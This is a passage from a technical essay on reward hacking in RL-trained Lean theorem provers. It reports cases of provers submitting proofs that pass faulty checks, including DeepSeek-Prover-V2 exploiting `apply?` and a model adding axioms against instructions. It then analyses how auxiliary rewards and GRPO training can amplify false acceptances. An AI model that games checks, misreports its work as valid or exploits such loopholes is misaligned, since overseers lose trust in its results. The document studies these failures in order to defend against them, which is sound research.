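The example that Vamshi and Yang print looks less calculated than DeepSeek's cardinal proofs. It concerns towers of powers of 2, and the claim is that a tower of height n and one of height n − 1 leave the same remainder when divided by n. The proof sets up an induction and tries several ordinary tactics on the main step. Only if they all fail does it fall back on `apply?`. The axiom report then reads:

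```
[propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

A person who had run out of ideas might write the same thing in the hope of getting a suggestion, and the harness would reward it whatever the reason.

The proofs that Vamshi and Yang's audit rejected had passed Kimina Lean Server's `sorry` check on Lean 4.15.0, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier forum discussion. Users there found that newer versions of Lean do print a `sorry` warning for DeepSeek's proofs, and the same server had flagged one of those proofs as incomplete. Vamshi and Yang sometimes call the check a "source-level" scan, so it may have searched the proof's text for the word `sorry` instead of using Lean's warnings. If so, their own harness was partly at fault. The audited counts are unaffected either way, because they come from the axiom report.

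Vamshi and Yang found no proofs that depended on `sorryAx` from the other two provers, and none from DeepSeek's model on miniF2F or two sets of physics problems. On one of the physics sets, the model wrote something resembling the known pattern for only 1 of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model didn't know enough formal physics to use the trick in a file that Lean would accept. The audit did not cover misformalized statements or redefined notation.

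### How strong the evidence is

These cases support different conclusions. A model that finds a bug on request shows an ability, while one that submits a worthless proof without being asked to shows a tendency, which may come from imitating human code. To show that the reward strengthened this tendency, researchers have to measure it during training or compare models trained under different rewards.

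| Case | What people observed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Many accepted proofs cheated. After a repair to the reward, fewer passed but a higher proportion were valid | Reinforced in training, strong evidence |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B in the GAR experiments | The prover altered far more statements when training carried no penalty for it | Reinforced in training, strong evidence |
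| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and `apply?` | Invalid proofs in DeepSeek's results and in a later audit | Unprompted use, strong evidence. Reinforced in training, probable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A few proofs with added axioms, against instructions | Unprompted use, a few cases |
| Bugs in Lean's kernel and compiled code | People found them with AI help in 2026 | Ability to find bugs on request |

DeepSeek's case is the hardest to judge because nobody outside the company has seen how often `apply?` appeared as training went on. Forum users argued about it at the time. Zhu first attributed the combination of `apply?` and the universe problem to coincidence, but changed position after testing the proofs, because the small model had used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". Xin's report that the previous prover never used `apply?` is also consistent with its use having developed during training.

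Jason Rute raised the main objection by asking why the model, if it had found a tactic that could close any goal, didn't use it everywhere. Leni Aniva, another contributor, guessed that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for that to happen. The trick may also have spread slowly because `apply?` went unnoticed only when the same proof also had a universe problem, so most attempts to use it would have earned no reward.

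The other provers in the audit give only weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because the provers differ in many other ways. Kimina-Prover's developers also built Kimina Lean Server. If they trained their prover with the server's stricter test, similar proofs would have earned no reward, which would explain why the audit found none from Kimina-Prover. In Rute's discussion, GasStationManager predicted that any prover trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit once it finds one, and urged developers to use the safest possible checks from the start of training.

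DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may also have learned to look for faulty statements. It derived a contradiction to prove `mathd_algebra_275`, a wrongly translated miniF2F problem that Kimina-Prover did not solve. This is weak evidence, since it is only one example and proof by contradiction is a normal technique.

GasStationManager reported that Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 used `native_decide`, but this is even weaker evidence of exploitation. Using a permitted tactic is an exploit only if it yields a false result, and none of the reported uses did.

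### Kernel bugs and Breitner's statement

People found the faults in Lean's kernel and compiled code in 2026 largely because they were looking for them, as Trail of Bits and the Lean FRO were. These discoveries are therefore weak evidence of what a prover does unprompted.

As of December 3, 2026, Breitner, who had spent months working on safer kernels, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Breitner had seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. Ramana Kumar's release of the Collatz disproof, for example, was part of a company launch.

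Breitner was writing about the kernel, and about agents that might choose to exploit a bug instead of doing the work. The statement's literal wording conflicts with the DeepSeek case, but DeepSeek's model wrote whole proofs in one go and benefited from a bug in Lean's error-reporting code that nobody had told it to look for. The statement is therefore good evidence that unprompted attacks on the kernel were rare or absent among the agents that Lean's developers had seen. It is weaker evidence about training runs inside companies, where outsiders rarely see the failed or suspicious attempts.

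The loopholes that provers have used without prompting are much simpler than a kernel bug. They include a missing warning, an editable statement and an added axiom. A prover can come across any of these by writing ordinary Lean, whereas the Collatz exploit needed metaprogramming. Provers may find exploits like that too, but if the harness has a simpler fault, they will probably be rewarded for exploiting that first.

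### A bet on the next year

In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256, payable to the winner's choice of charity, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will mislead experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it on the Lean forum. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the statement is subtly wrong or that the proof exploits a bug.

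The person betting that this will happen has about eight years of experience with formal methods and also works in computer security. The bettor argues that companies have a financial incentive to find tasks that a program can check automatically, that theorem proving is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. Security research is another reason for pessimism, since attackers have found ways into systems that the designers never considered, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips. The bettor also wonders whether some of the kernel bugs that OpenAI reported were discovered when a model exploited them during training. This remains speculation, since de Moura's published account describes a deliberate search.

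The opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, agrees with much of this and expects more soundness bugs to appear and some models to cheat, but disputes that experts would take more than two days to notice. Lean programmers can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that passes one check tends to fail another. For example, Lean's elaborator rejects the Collatz declaration that the kernel accepted. Code that interferes with Lean also has to call a small number of distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Because comparator exports a proof as plain data, experts can examine it in a fresh Lean process without running any of the submission's code.

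These are good reasons to expect experts to find an exploit in a short file, but they are less convincing for very large proofs. Models can produce 100 million lines of code, and the opponent worries about a small exploit inside a huge proof. The opponent also admits to having thought less about wrong statements, which are probably the easier way to win the bet. Comparator cannot detect wrong statements, and checking one that rests on thousands of lines of new definitions could easily take more than 48 hours. But if the flaw were an honest translation error, the bet would be won without any model having exploited anything.

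Even if the opponent wins, that would do little to reassure someone running a training harness. The opponent relies on skilled people who are already suspicious and have two days to study one proof, whereas a training run gives the reward before anyone has checked the proof.

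## Why auxiliary rewards are thought safe, and the premise they share

A training run can reward false proofs even when only Lean's acceptance earns a reward. Many developers add auxiliary rewards to this final reward. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) point out in *FormalRewardBench* that, with the final reward alone, a proof that fails at the last step earns the same 0 as one that was wrong from the start. An auxiliary reward can distinguish the two, but it is usually a cruder measure of success than Lean's check. Developers therefore need a reason to think it won't train the prover toward the wrong behavior, and the usual reasons all depend on the final reward.

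### Two systems with auxiliary rewards

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) scores every tactic as well as the whole proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the final reward is 1 and each tactic scores 1. If Lean rejects it, the final reward is 0, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The prover makes four attempts at each problem, and training subtracts their average final reward from each tactic's score. If Lean accepts two of the four, a tactic in an accepted proof ends up with +0.5 and one that causes an error with −0.6.

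The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the prover STP-Lean solved 57.9% of miniF2F when trained with the final reward alone, 56.8% with tactic scores alone, and 59.2% with both. On ProofNet, adding the tactic scores made no difference with 64 attempts.

Tactic scores can also favour useless steps. On one olympiad problem about an unknown function, the trained prover substituted nine pairs of values into the given equation, then called a tactic that cannot handle such problems. The substitutions were valid but did not advance the proof, and the scoring rule would give them the milder penalty.

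*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to prove that programs meet their specifications. The model first splits a goal into lemmas, and it is rewarded for the split before it proves them. A split scores 0 unless Lean verifies that the lemmas together imply the goal and random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma. Without the testing, the model could satisfy Lean by proposing a false lemma, which can imply any goal but can't be proved.

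A split that passes both tests scores higher the simpler its lemmas are. Li and colleagues measure difficulty by counting operators, such as "and", "equals" and calls to the program's functions. In their example, the goal has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. The score is

1 − (combined difficulty of the lemmas) / (difficulty of the goal)

The combined difficulty is a smoothed version of the maximum, so simplifying either lemma improves the score. With a smoothing constant of 1, the combined difficulty is 8.3 and the score is 0.54. The trained model proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, while the best other system tested proved 23.8%. Much of that advantage probably comes from splitting goals at all, but the score was a good predictor of which goals the model could go on to prove.

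### The ranking argument

One argument for safety is that the final reward is larger than all the auxiliary credit an attempt can collect. Suppose the auxiliary credit for an attempt lies between 0 and b, where b is less than 1.

1. An accepted proof earns at least 1.
2. A rejected attempt earns at most b.
3. Every accepted proof therefore ranks above every rejected attempt.

Kim and Yun's scores produce this ranking because a rejected attempt never gets a positive score. Li and colleagues' decomposition score doesn't fit the argument, since a split can score close to 1 before the model has proved any lemma. In Vamshi and Yang's search, the critic's rating could count as much as Lean's verdict.

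Even with a perfect checker, the argument is weaker than it seems, because it is about how single attempts rank, while training optimizes the average reward. If b is 0.3, a prover that never proves a theorem but always collects the full auxiliary credit averages 0.30, while one that proves it in 10% of attempts and gets no auxiliary credit averages only 0.10. Li and colleagues describe a related problem in which simply combining the decomposition score with the reward for finished proofs lets the score dominate, and the model stops getting better at finishing proofs. They therefore used the score only to train decomposition, and taught the model to write proofs by imitating successful ones.

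False acceptances cause a worse problem. A policy is a prover regarded as a rule that determines how likely it is to write each possible attempt. Suppose an honest policy proves a hard theorem in 5% of its attempts. Another policy exploits a fault and gets false proofs accepted in 60% of its attempts. Auxiliary credit is at most 0.3 per attempt. The average rewards are:

- Honest policy: at most 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35
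- Exploiting policy: at least 0.60 + 0 = 0.60

This comparison gives the honest policy full auxiliary credit on every attempt and the exploiting policy none, but the exploiting policy still scores 0.25 higher. The argument is also right about how single attempts rank, with accepted proofs at the top. A false proof earns at least 1, and an honest failure earns at most 0.3.

A developer could reverse the averages by giving honest attempts more than 0.55 in auxiliary reward and the others none. But an auxiliary reward that could distinguish honest attempts from the others would be a better check than the harness, and the developer should use it to decide the final reward.

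### Bonuses for accepted proofs only

A developer can also pay auxiliary credit only when Lean accepts the proof. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to shorten existing Lean proofs in this way. If Lean accepts the new proof and it is no longer than the old one, the reward is

(old length − new length) / old length

and otherwise it is 0. (The paper prints the formula with its sign reversed.) Their full method shortened one proof of a Putnam problem from 1,097 tokens to 76, which would earn 0.93.

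The argument that these bonuses are safe assumes only that a rejected attempt earns nothing. A prover therefore can't collect partial credit for rejected attempts, the way the prover that always got 0.3 did. But the bonuses don't help with theorems the prover cannot yet prove, so they are better suited to improving proofs than to finding them.

If every accepted proof is genuine, the worst likely outcome is that the prover neglects some theorems to earn larger bonuses on others. If some accepted proofs are false, they earn bonuses too, possibly larger ones than honest proofs do. Under the final reward alone, a false proof and a genuine one both earn 1. Adding a bonus for short proofs favours the false proof, because an exploit can leave out the mathematics. For example, a hypothetical ten-token submission that exploits a fault would earn 0.99 for replacing the Putnam proof, while an impressive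 honest improvement would earn 0.93.

Kim and Yun also give positive scores only to tactics in accepted proofs. If Lean's output led the harness to accept a proof wrongly, every tactic in that proof would score 1, including the one that exploited the fault. They used a pre-release of Lean 4.9.0, the version in which a missing warning let DeepSeek's prover benefit from `apply?`, so a harness that relied only on Lean's messages might have accepted the same kind of proof.

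### Potential-based shaping

The most rigorous argument that auxiliary rewards are safe comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proves that a certain kind never changes which policies are best.

An attempt passes through a series of states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The first state is the theorem with no proof yet, each later state is the partial proof after one more step, and s_N is the finished attempt. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. It might be the share of subgoals the prover has closed so far. Each step then earns the change in potential:

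credit for a step = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

For an attempt with three steps, the credits add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens in an attempt of any length. This is called a telescoping sum, and it leaves only the two ends:

total auxiliary credit = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

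Every attempt at a given theorem starts from the same state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If the potential is also 0 at the end of every attempt, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the prover does. Adding the same amount to every attempt's reward can't change which policy has the highest average reward.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the final potential has to be 0. In its counterexample, one choice leads to an end state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another to an end state with reward 100 and potential 10. If later rewards count in full, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the choice with no real reward. The equivalent mistake with a prover would be to let a failed attempt keep its credit for closed subgoals. An attempt that hits a length limit has also ended, so it must lose its credit too.

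A prover that closes three of four subgoals and then fails therefore collects 0.75 along the way and loses it at the end. Shaping helps because the credit arrives at the step that earned it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping gives these algorithms a head start without changing their goal. The algorithm that Kim and Yun used keeps no such estimates, so the equivalence does not apply directly to their prover.

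Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, adding anything other than a change in a potential may give a worse policy the highest reward, apart from simple rescaling of the original reward. Critics' scores and length bonuses are not usually changes in a potential, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that adding them leaves the best policy unchanged.

Kim and Yun use shaping to explain their tactic scores but rightly disclaim any guarantee. They construct a potential for each attempt by working backwards from its end. In an accepted proof with six tactics, the scores add up to 6, so the potential at the start must be −6. In a rejected attempt with six tactics and its first error at the fourth, the scores add up to −0.45, so the starting potential must be 0.45. Both attempts begin with the same unproved theorem, but its potential is different in each. The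 potentials still cancel within each attempt, but the total is no longer the same for every attempt.

Even when used correctly, shaping doesn't help against false acceptances. In the earlier example, the honest policy has an acceptance probability of 0.05 and the exploiting policy has 0.60. If the starting potential is 0.2, shaping lowers their average rewards to −0.15 and 0.40, so the exploiting policy is still ahead by 0.55. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the final reward, even if that policy produces only false proofs.

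### From acceptance to true success

All three arguments are about acceptance. Ranking places accepted proofs first, the bonus gives credit only to accepted proofs, and shaping preserves the policy with the highest acceptance probability. Each argument supports a conclusion about true success only with the premise that A implies S, meaning that every submission the harness accepts contains a valid proof of the intended claim.

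Some researchers state this premise as a fact. Ulusan and colleagues call verifiable rewards "cheap, scalable, and perfectly accurate" and say they have no reward hacking issues, meaning that a model can't earn them without doing the intended task. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) dispute a similar claim from a survey, which argues that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They disagree partly because Lean's kernel certifies only the formal statement. The premise also holds only if the proof uses permitted axioms, the kernel is correct and the harness reports results accurately, and earlier sections described failures of each.

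*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the training objective does not distinguish correct responses from hacks, and an auxiliary reward from a language model is unlikely to do so either. Ulusan and colleagues tested whether models could tell a correct Lean proof from an incorrect one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. When it compared the two proofs directly and had to give the same answer in both orders, it was right in 59.8%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B got 13.7% and 9.4% on the same two tests. Newer models probably do better, but results like these explain why developers want the final verdict to come from Lean. They also mean that a false proof that gets past the harness has a fair chance of getting a good score from the language model too.

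### How much a faulty check can cost

The premise that A implies S is never certain, so it helps to know how much a developer loses when the premise is only nearly true. For a policy π, let S(π) be the probability of true success and A(π) the probability of acceptance, both averaged over the training problems. Suppose that for every policy, a false acceptance has probability at most e and a missed success has probability at most d.

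Let a be the policy with the highest probability of acceptance and h the policy with the highest probability of true success. Then:

1. S(a) ≥ A(a) − e, because false acceptances make up at most e of A(a).
2. A(a) ≥ A(h), because no policy has a higher acceptance probability than a.
3. A(h) ≥ S(h) − d, because the harness misses at most d of h's successes.

Putting these together gives

S(a) ≥ S(h) − e − d

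Training aims for the policy with the highest acceptance rate, and that policy's true success rate is therefore within e + d of the best possible. If the best policy proves 50% of the problems, with e = 0.02 and d = 0.03, the policy that training aims for proves at least 45%.

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose h succeeds in 60% of attempts but the harness misses a sixth of those successes, so its acceptance probability is 0.50. A policy with an acceptance probability of 0.51, all of it from false proofs, would score higher than h. The loss in true success would then be 0.60, just under the limit e + d, which is 0.61.

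Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a more general bound for any decision based on an imperfect measure of success, and showed that it is tight. Under this bound, underestimates do little harm as long as the measure is roughly right about one good choice, but a single large overestimate can ruin the decision.

The same asymmetry appears in the derivation above. Step 3 involves only the missed successes of h, so d doesn't need to cover every policy. This is a good reason for strict checks. If a harness rejects `native_decide`, a policy that always uses the tactic may lose every reward it deserves, but by this measure that doesn't count against the harness as long as an equally good policy doesn't need the tactic. Step 1 involves the false acceptances of a, and nobody knows in advance which policy a will be, so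 the limit e has to hold for every policy that training might choose.

### Why e is not an error rate

A developer might test a harness on 10,000 failed proofs by honest authors and find that it accepts none. This is good evidence that the harness rarely makes mistakes on honest work, but almost no evidence about e, which is set by the policy with the most false acceptances, and that policy may use the same trick every time. DeepSeek's harness might well have passed such a test before `apply?` appeared in its prover's proofs.

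*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with fixed error rates instead. It defines

J = 1 − (rate of false positives) − (rate of false negatives)

and predicts that a model learns as long as J is above 0, with errors mainly slowing it down. A harness that accepts 1% of wrong attempts and rejects 3% of correct ones has a J of 0.96, which seems close to perfect. That is reassuring if every wrong attempt has the same 1% chance of acceptance. But if the 1% consists entirely of attempts that use one reliable trick, a policy that always uses the trick has a false acceptance probability of 1.

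Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They suspect that tests on a fixed set of answers understate how often a model in training triggers such errors, though nobody has measured this directly.

### Bounded and universal gaps

Some faults put a limit on e. If the problem set contains a weakened statement, a prover can use it only when training presents that problem. In the *Formal Conjectures* audit, 3 of 100 statements were weaker than intended. If that were also their share of a training set, weakened statements could contribute at most 0.03 to e, whatever the policy. A developer can estimate this limit by auditing the statements before training, without predicting what the prover will do. The audit should weight each problem by how often training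 presents it.

False statements don't add to e by themselves, because a prover can earn a reward for one only through some other fault. They can still be common. In experiments by Li and colleagues, random testing found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 tasks, or 11%.

A gap is universal if one exploit works on every problem. Any fault that allows a proof of `False` is universal, since every statement follows from `False`. A policy could then paste the same few lines into each attempt, which would push e to 1. The bound would then guarantee only that the best policy for acceptance has a true success rate within 1 of the highest achievable, which holds for any two probabilities.

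| Gap | Problems that one exploit can reach | Most it can add to e |
|---|---|---|
| A weakened or vacuous statement in the problem set | That problem | Its share of training |
| A faulty definition that several problems use | The problems whose statements it weakens | Their share of training |
| A false axiom in a shared file, if the harness permits it | Every problem that imports the file | Up to 1 |
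| Statements that the prover writes, with a judge it can fool | Every problem | Up to 1 |
| Added axioms or placeholders that the harness overlooks | Every problem | Up to 1 |
| A usable soundness bug in every kernel that the harness runs | Every problem | Up to 1 |

The `apply?` fault is harder to classify. It occurred only when the same proof had a universe problem, but a prover could introduce one itself. The fault could therefore have affected many more theorems than it did, so the few invalid proofs people found are a poor guide to e.

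The last column doesn't reflect how hard an exploit is to find. A missing warning and an obscure kernel bug can each raise e to 1, although a prover is much more likely to find the missing warning. If e covers every possible policy, a single undiscovered kernel bug makes the bound useless, because one of those policies exploits it every time.

Developers can get a smaller e by considering only policies that training could plausibly reach. The derivation still works if a and h are the best policies within that set. But e then depends partly on a judgement about what the prover will discover, which may be wrong. Kim and Yun's training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes distant policies harder to reach. Buckman and colleagues show that penalties of this general kind can limit the harm from overestimates, but also hold the learner back from better policies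 far from the starting point.

### Which arguments survive

If all the gaps are bounded and small, each argument still supports a guarantee about averages. These guarantees can be compared using the earlier figures, where the best policy proves 50% of the problems, e is 0.02 and d is 0.03.

The shaping argument still holds. Shaping gives every attempt at a problem the same total credit, so the policy with the highest reward still proves at least 45%.

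The bonus argument also survives, with a larger loss. Suppose an accepted proof earns the usual 1 plus a bonus of at most b. The policy with the highest total reward must then have an acceptance probability of at least A(h)/(1 + b), since otherwise even the full bonus on every accepted proof would leave it behind h. Its true success is therefore at least

(S(h) − d)/(1 + b) − e

With b at 0.3, this is about 34%. False proofs may earn the largest bonuses, but only on the problems with faulty statements.

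The ranking argument gives the weakest guarantee. When rejected attempts can also earn up to b, a policy whose acceptance rate is lower by b can make up the difference with auxiliary credit. The bound becomes e + d + b, so the policy with the highest reward proves at least 15%. On a theorem that the best policy proves in only 5% of attempts, the bound guarantees nothing, even with a perfect checker. The ranking argument can therefore justify auxiliary credit only when it is small compared with the success rate the developer hopes for.

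A stronger claim is that the top-ranked attempt at any problem is a genuine proof. Both this claim and the claim that a bonus never goes to a false proof need an incorruptible check, because they fail on every problem where the harness accepts a false proof.

All three arguments fail if training can reach a universal fault, because e may then be close to 1 whatever form the auxiliary reward takes. A developer who wants to use an unreliable critic and rely on Lean for the final check should therefore deal with universal faults first. The guarantee is still useful if 3% of the training statements are weakened, but not if the harness fails to detect added axioms, even if no prover has used one yet.

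## How training multiplies false acceptances

The e + d bound concerns the policy that training aims for. A real run starts from an existing model and changes it a little at a time, so what the prover learns depends on which accepted proofs it produces during the run. A trick that appears in one attempt in a thousand barely affects a harness's measured error rate, but it may supply most of the rewards on a theorem that the prover can almost never prove.

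### One training update

Many provers learn by group-relative training, whose best-known version is called GRPO. The prover makes several attempts at one theorem, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. In the formula that Gupta and Joshi give, an attempt's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

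Suppose the prover makes eight attempts at a hard theorem. Seven are honest failures that earn 0, and the eighth is a false proof that the harness accepts, so it earns 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are:

- False proof: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65
- Each honest failure: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The update pushes the prover towards the false proof and away from the seven honest attempts, some of which may have been nearly right. If the harness had rejected the false proof, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the group would have had no effect.

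The same false proof has less influence when the theorem is easy. If the harness accepts seven of the eight attempts, including the false one, each accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.38. This is a seventh of the advantage the false proof had before, and each of the six correct proofs is reinforced equally.

### The best policy near the starting model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing attempt y, π(y) the trained prover's probability, and R(y) the attempt's total reward. From here on, b is the weight of the penalty, and no longer the limit on auxiliary credit. Training then tries to maximize

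(average of R(y)) − b × (average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)))

where both averages are over the trained prover's attempts. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Giving attempt y slightly more probability changes this total at the rate

R(y) − b ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − b

At the optimum the rate must be the same for every attempt, since otherwise moving probability from an attempt with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

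π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other policy does as well.

An accepted false proof earns 1 + aF, where aF is its auxiliary reward, and an accepted true proof earns 1 + aT. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z and the final reward of 1:

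π(false)/π(true) = π₀(false)/π₀(true) × exp((aF − aT)/b)

If genuine proofs and false acceptances earn the same auxiliary reward, training does not change their ratio. It makes both more common and rejected attempts less common, which is enough to do a lot of damage on a hard theorem.

Suppose the starting model has a 0.1% chance of producing an accepted false proof and a 0.01% chance of producing a true one, with b = 0.1 and no auxiliary rewards. Training multiplies each accepted proof's probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and then divides it by Z. Acceptance rises from 0.11% to 96%, and 91% of the accepted proofs are false. The chance of a true proof also rises, from 0.01% to about 9%, but it would have reached 69% if the harness had rejected the false proofs.

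The table compares this with an easy problem, on which the starting model already has a 30% chance of a true proof.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of an accepted false proof | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Starting chance of a true proof | 0.01% | 30% |
| Acceptance after training | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| False share of accepted proofs | 91% | 0.3% |
| False share if aF − aT = 0.2 | 98.7% | 2.4% |

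In the last row, an auxiliary reward that favours false proofs by 0.2 multiplies the ratio by e², about 7.4. If true proofs earned 0.2 more instead, 58% of the accepted proofs on the hard problem would still be false.

A weaker penalty makes small differences in auxiliary reward matter much more. In the earlier example of a bonus for short proofs, the exploit earned 0.99 and the honest proof 0.93. That difference of 0.06 multiplies the ratio by 1.8 when b = 0.1 and by about 400 when b = 0.01.

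### Why real training can end up worse

These figures describe an optimum that a real run may never reach. Some developers also leave out the penalty, and then nothing in the objective keeps the ratio at its starting value. *Rate or Fate?* models group-relative training without the penalty and predicts that the good answer that was most likely at the start will eventually displace all the others. The model was built for correct answers, but the reward depends only on acceptance, so a false proof that the harness always accepts should behave like a good answer. On the hard problem above, the false proof starts out ten times as likely as a correct one.

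*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reaches a similar result for a simple policy with one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer. The wrong answer's share of acceptances grows whenever it is more likely than the correct one. Dymetman expects the model to concentrate on a few outputs even with a penalty, because a real model can't represent the ideal policy exactly. As b gets smaller, the model can do better by concentrating on a few accepted outputs than by keeping the original variety.

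The formula also treats each theorem separately, but a prover uses the same weights for all of them. A genuine proof of one theorem usually helps little with the next, while a trick that works on any theorem is reinforced by every hard theorem in the training set. The prover may then start using the trick on easy theorems too, including ones it could have proved.

### How auxiliary credit can lead to a loophole

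Some exploits require several conditions, and a prover is unlikely to meet them all by chance. DeepSeek's false proofs, for example, needed both `apply?` and an unresolved universe level. Suppose a prover uses `apply?` to close a subgoal in 1% of attempts, and a universe problem independently occurs in 0.1%. Both would then occur in one attempt in 100,000.

Now suppose the harness gives partial credit for every subgoal that closes without an error message. `apply?` earns this credit even when the harness later rejects the proof for other reasons. If the credit makes the prover use `apply?` in half of its attempts, the two ingredients occur together in one attempt in 2,000, 50 times as often as before. The final reward then reinforces the combination directly.

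Keeping the partial credit small does not necessarily help. If all eight attempts in a group fail and one of them earns 0.1 for an improperly closed goal, the average is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033. That attempt's advantage is again 2.65, the same as for a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the credit. On theorems that the prover never proves, partial credit is the only signal, however small it is.

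Potential-based shaping protects against this when the algorithm scores whole attempts, because the shaping credit cancels when attempts are compared. But if the algorithm credits each step separately, which is the usual reason for shaping, a potential that counts an improperly closed goal as progress will encourage the prover to close goals that way. A better remedy is to hold subgoals to the same standard as finished proofs, giving credit only when the kernel accepts the subgoal's proof and its axiom report is clean.

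### Experiments with random errors

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of error if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward. In their main experiment, they decided afresh for each group of attempts whether to invert all its test results, turning passes into failures and failures into passes.

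When up to 20% of groups had inversions, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from clean training. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. The experiment had only a few runs per setting, so the true losses could be larger. At 20%, for example, the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

Training can tolerate some inverted rewards because the updates still point the right way on average. Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 60% of it when p is 0.2. This makes the updates weaker and noisier.

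This tolerance has limits. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted rewards. More importantly for provers, random errors give the model nothing to learn, because no feature of a wrong answer makes it more likely to be accepted. A faulty harness, by contrast, accepts the same false proof every time. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors.

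### Experiments with errors a model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the right answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word.

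The final success rate depended heavily on which word was the password. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the password was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. With "python", it learned to write code and invent the code's output, so training reinforced a habit that made correct answers less likely.

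Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended mainly on how often the model used the phrase at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Among phrases that went with bad answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones tended to die out before the model could exploit them. This is some evidence for the worry about auxiliary credit, because credit that makes a bad habit common could lead to collapse where the habit would otherwise probably have died out.

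The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one setting, the checker accepted answers that were too high or too low by up to a fixed percentage, and learning stalled. When it accepted errors in only one direction, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to err consistently in that direction.

False rejections did much less harm than false acceptances. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning. One model got around this by switching to Chinese, and the other learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified. This supports using strict harnesses for theorem provers.

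The researchers in those experiments planted the loophole, whereas *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies one that comes from a common way of checking answers. The task gives a model descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary checker only tests whether the answer gives each train the right label, so it also accepts a list such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound".

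The stricter checker renames the trains before it tests the rule, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of train names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. They scored both copies with both checkers, on a scale with a maximum reward of 10.

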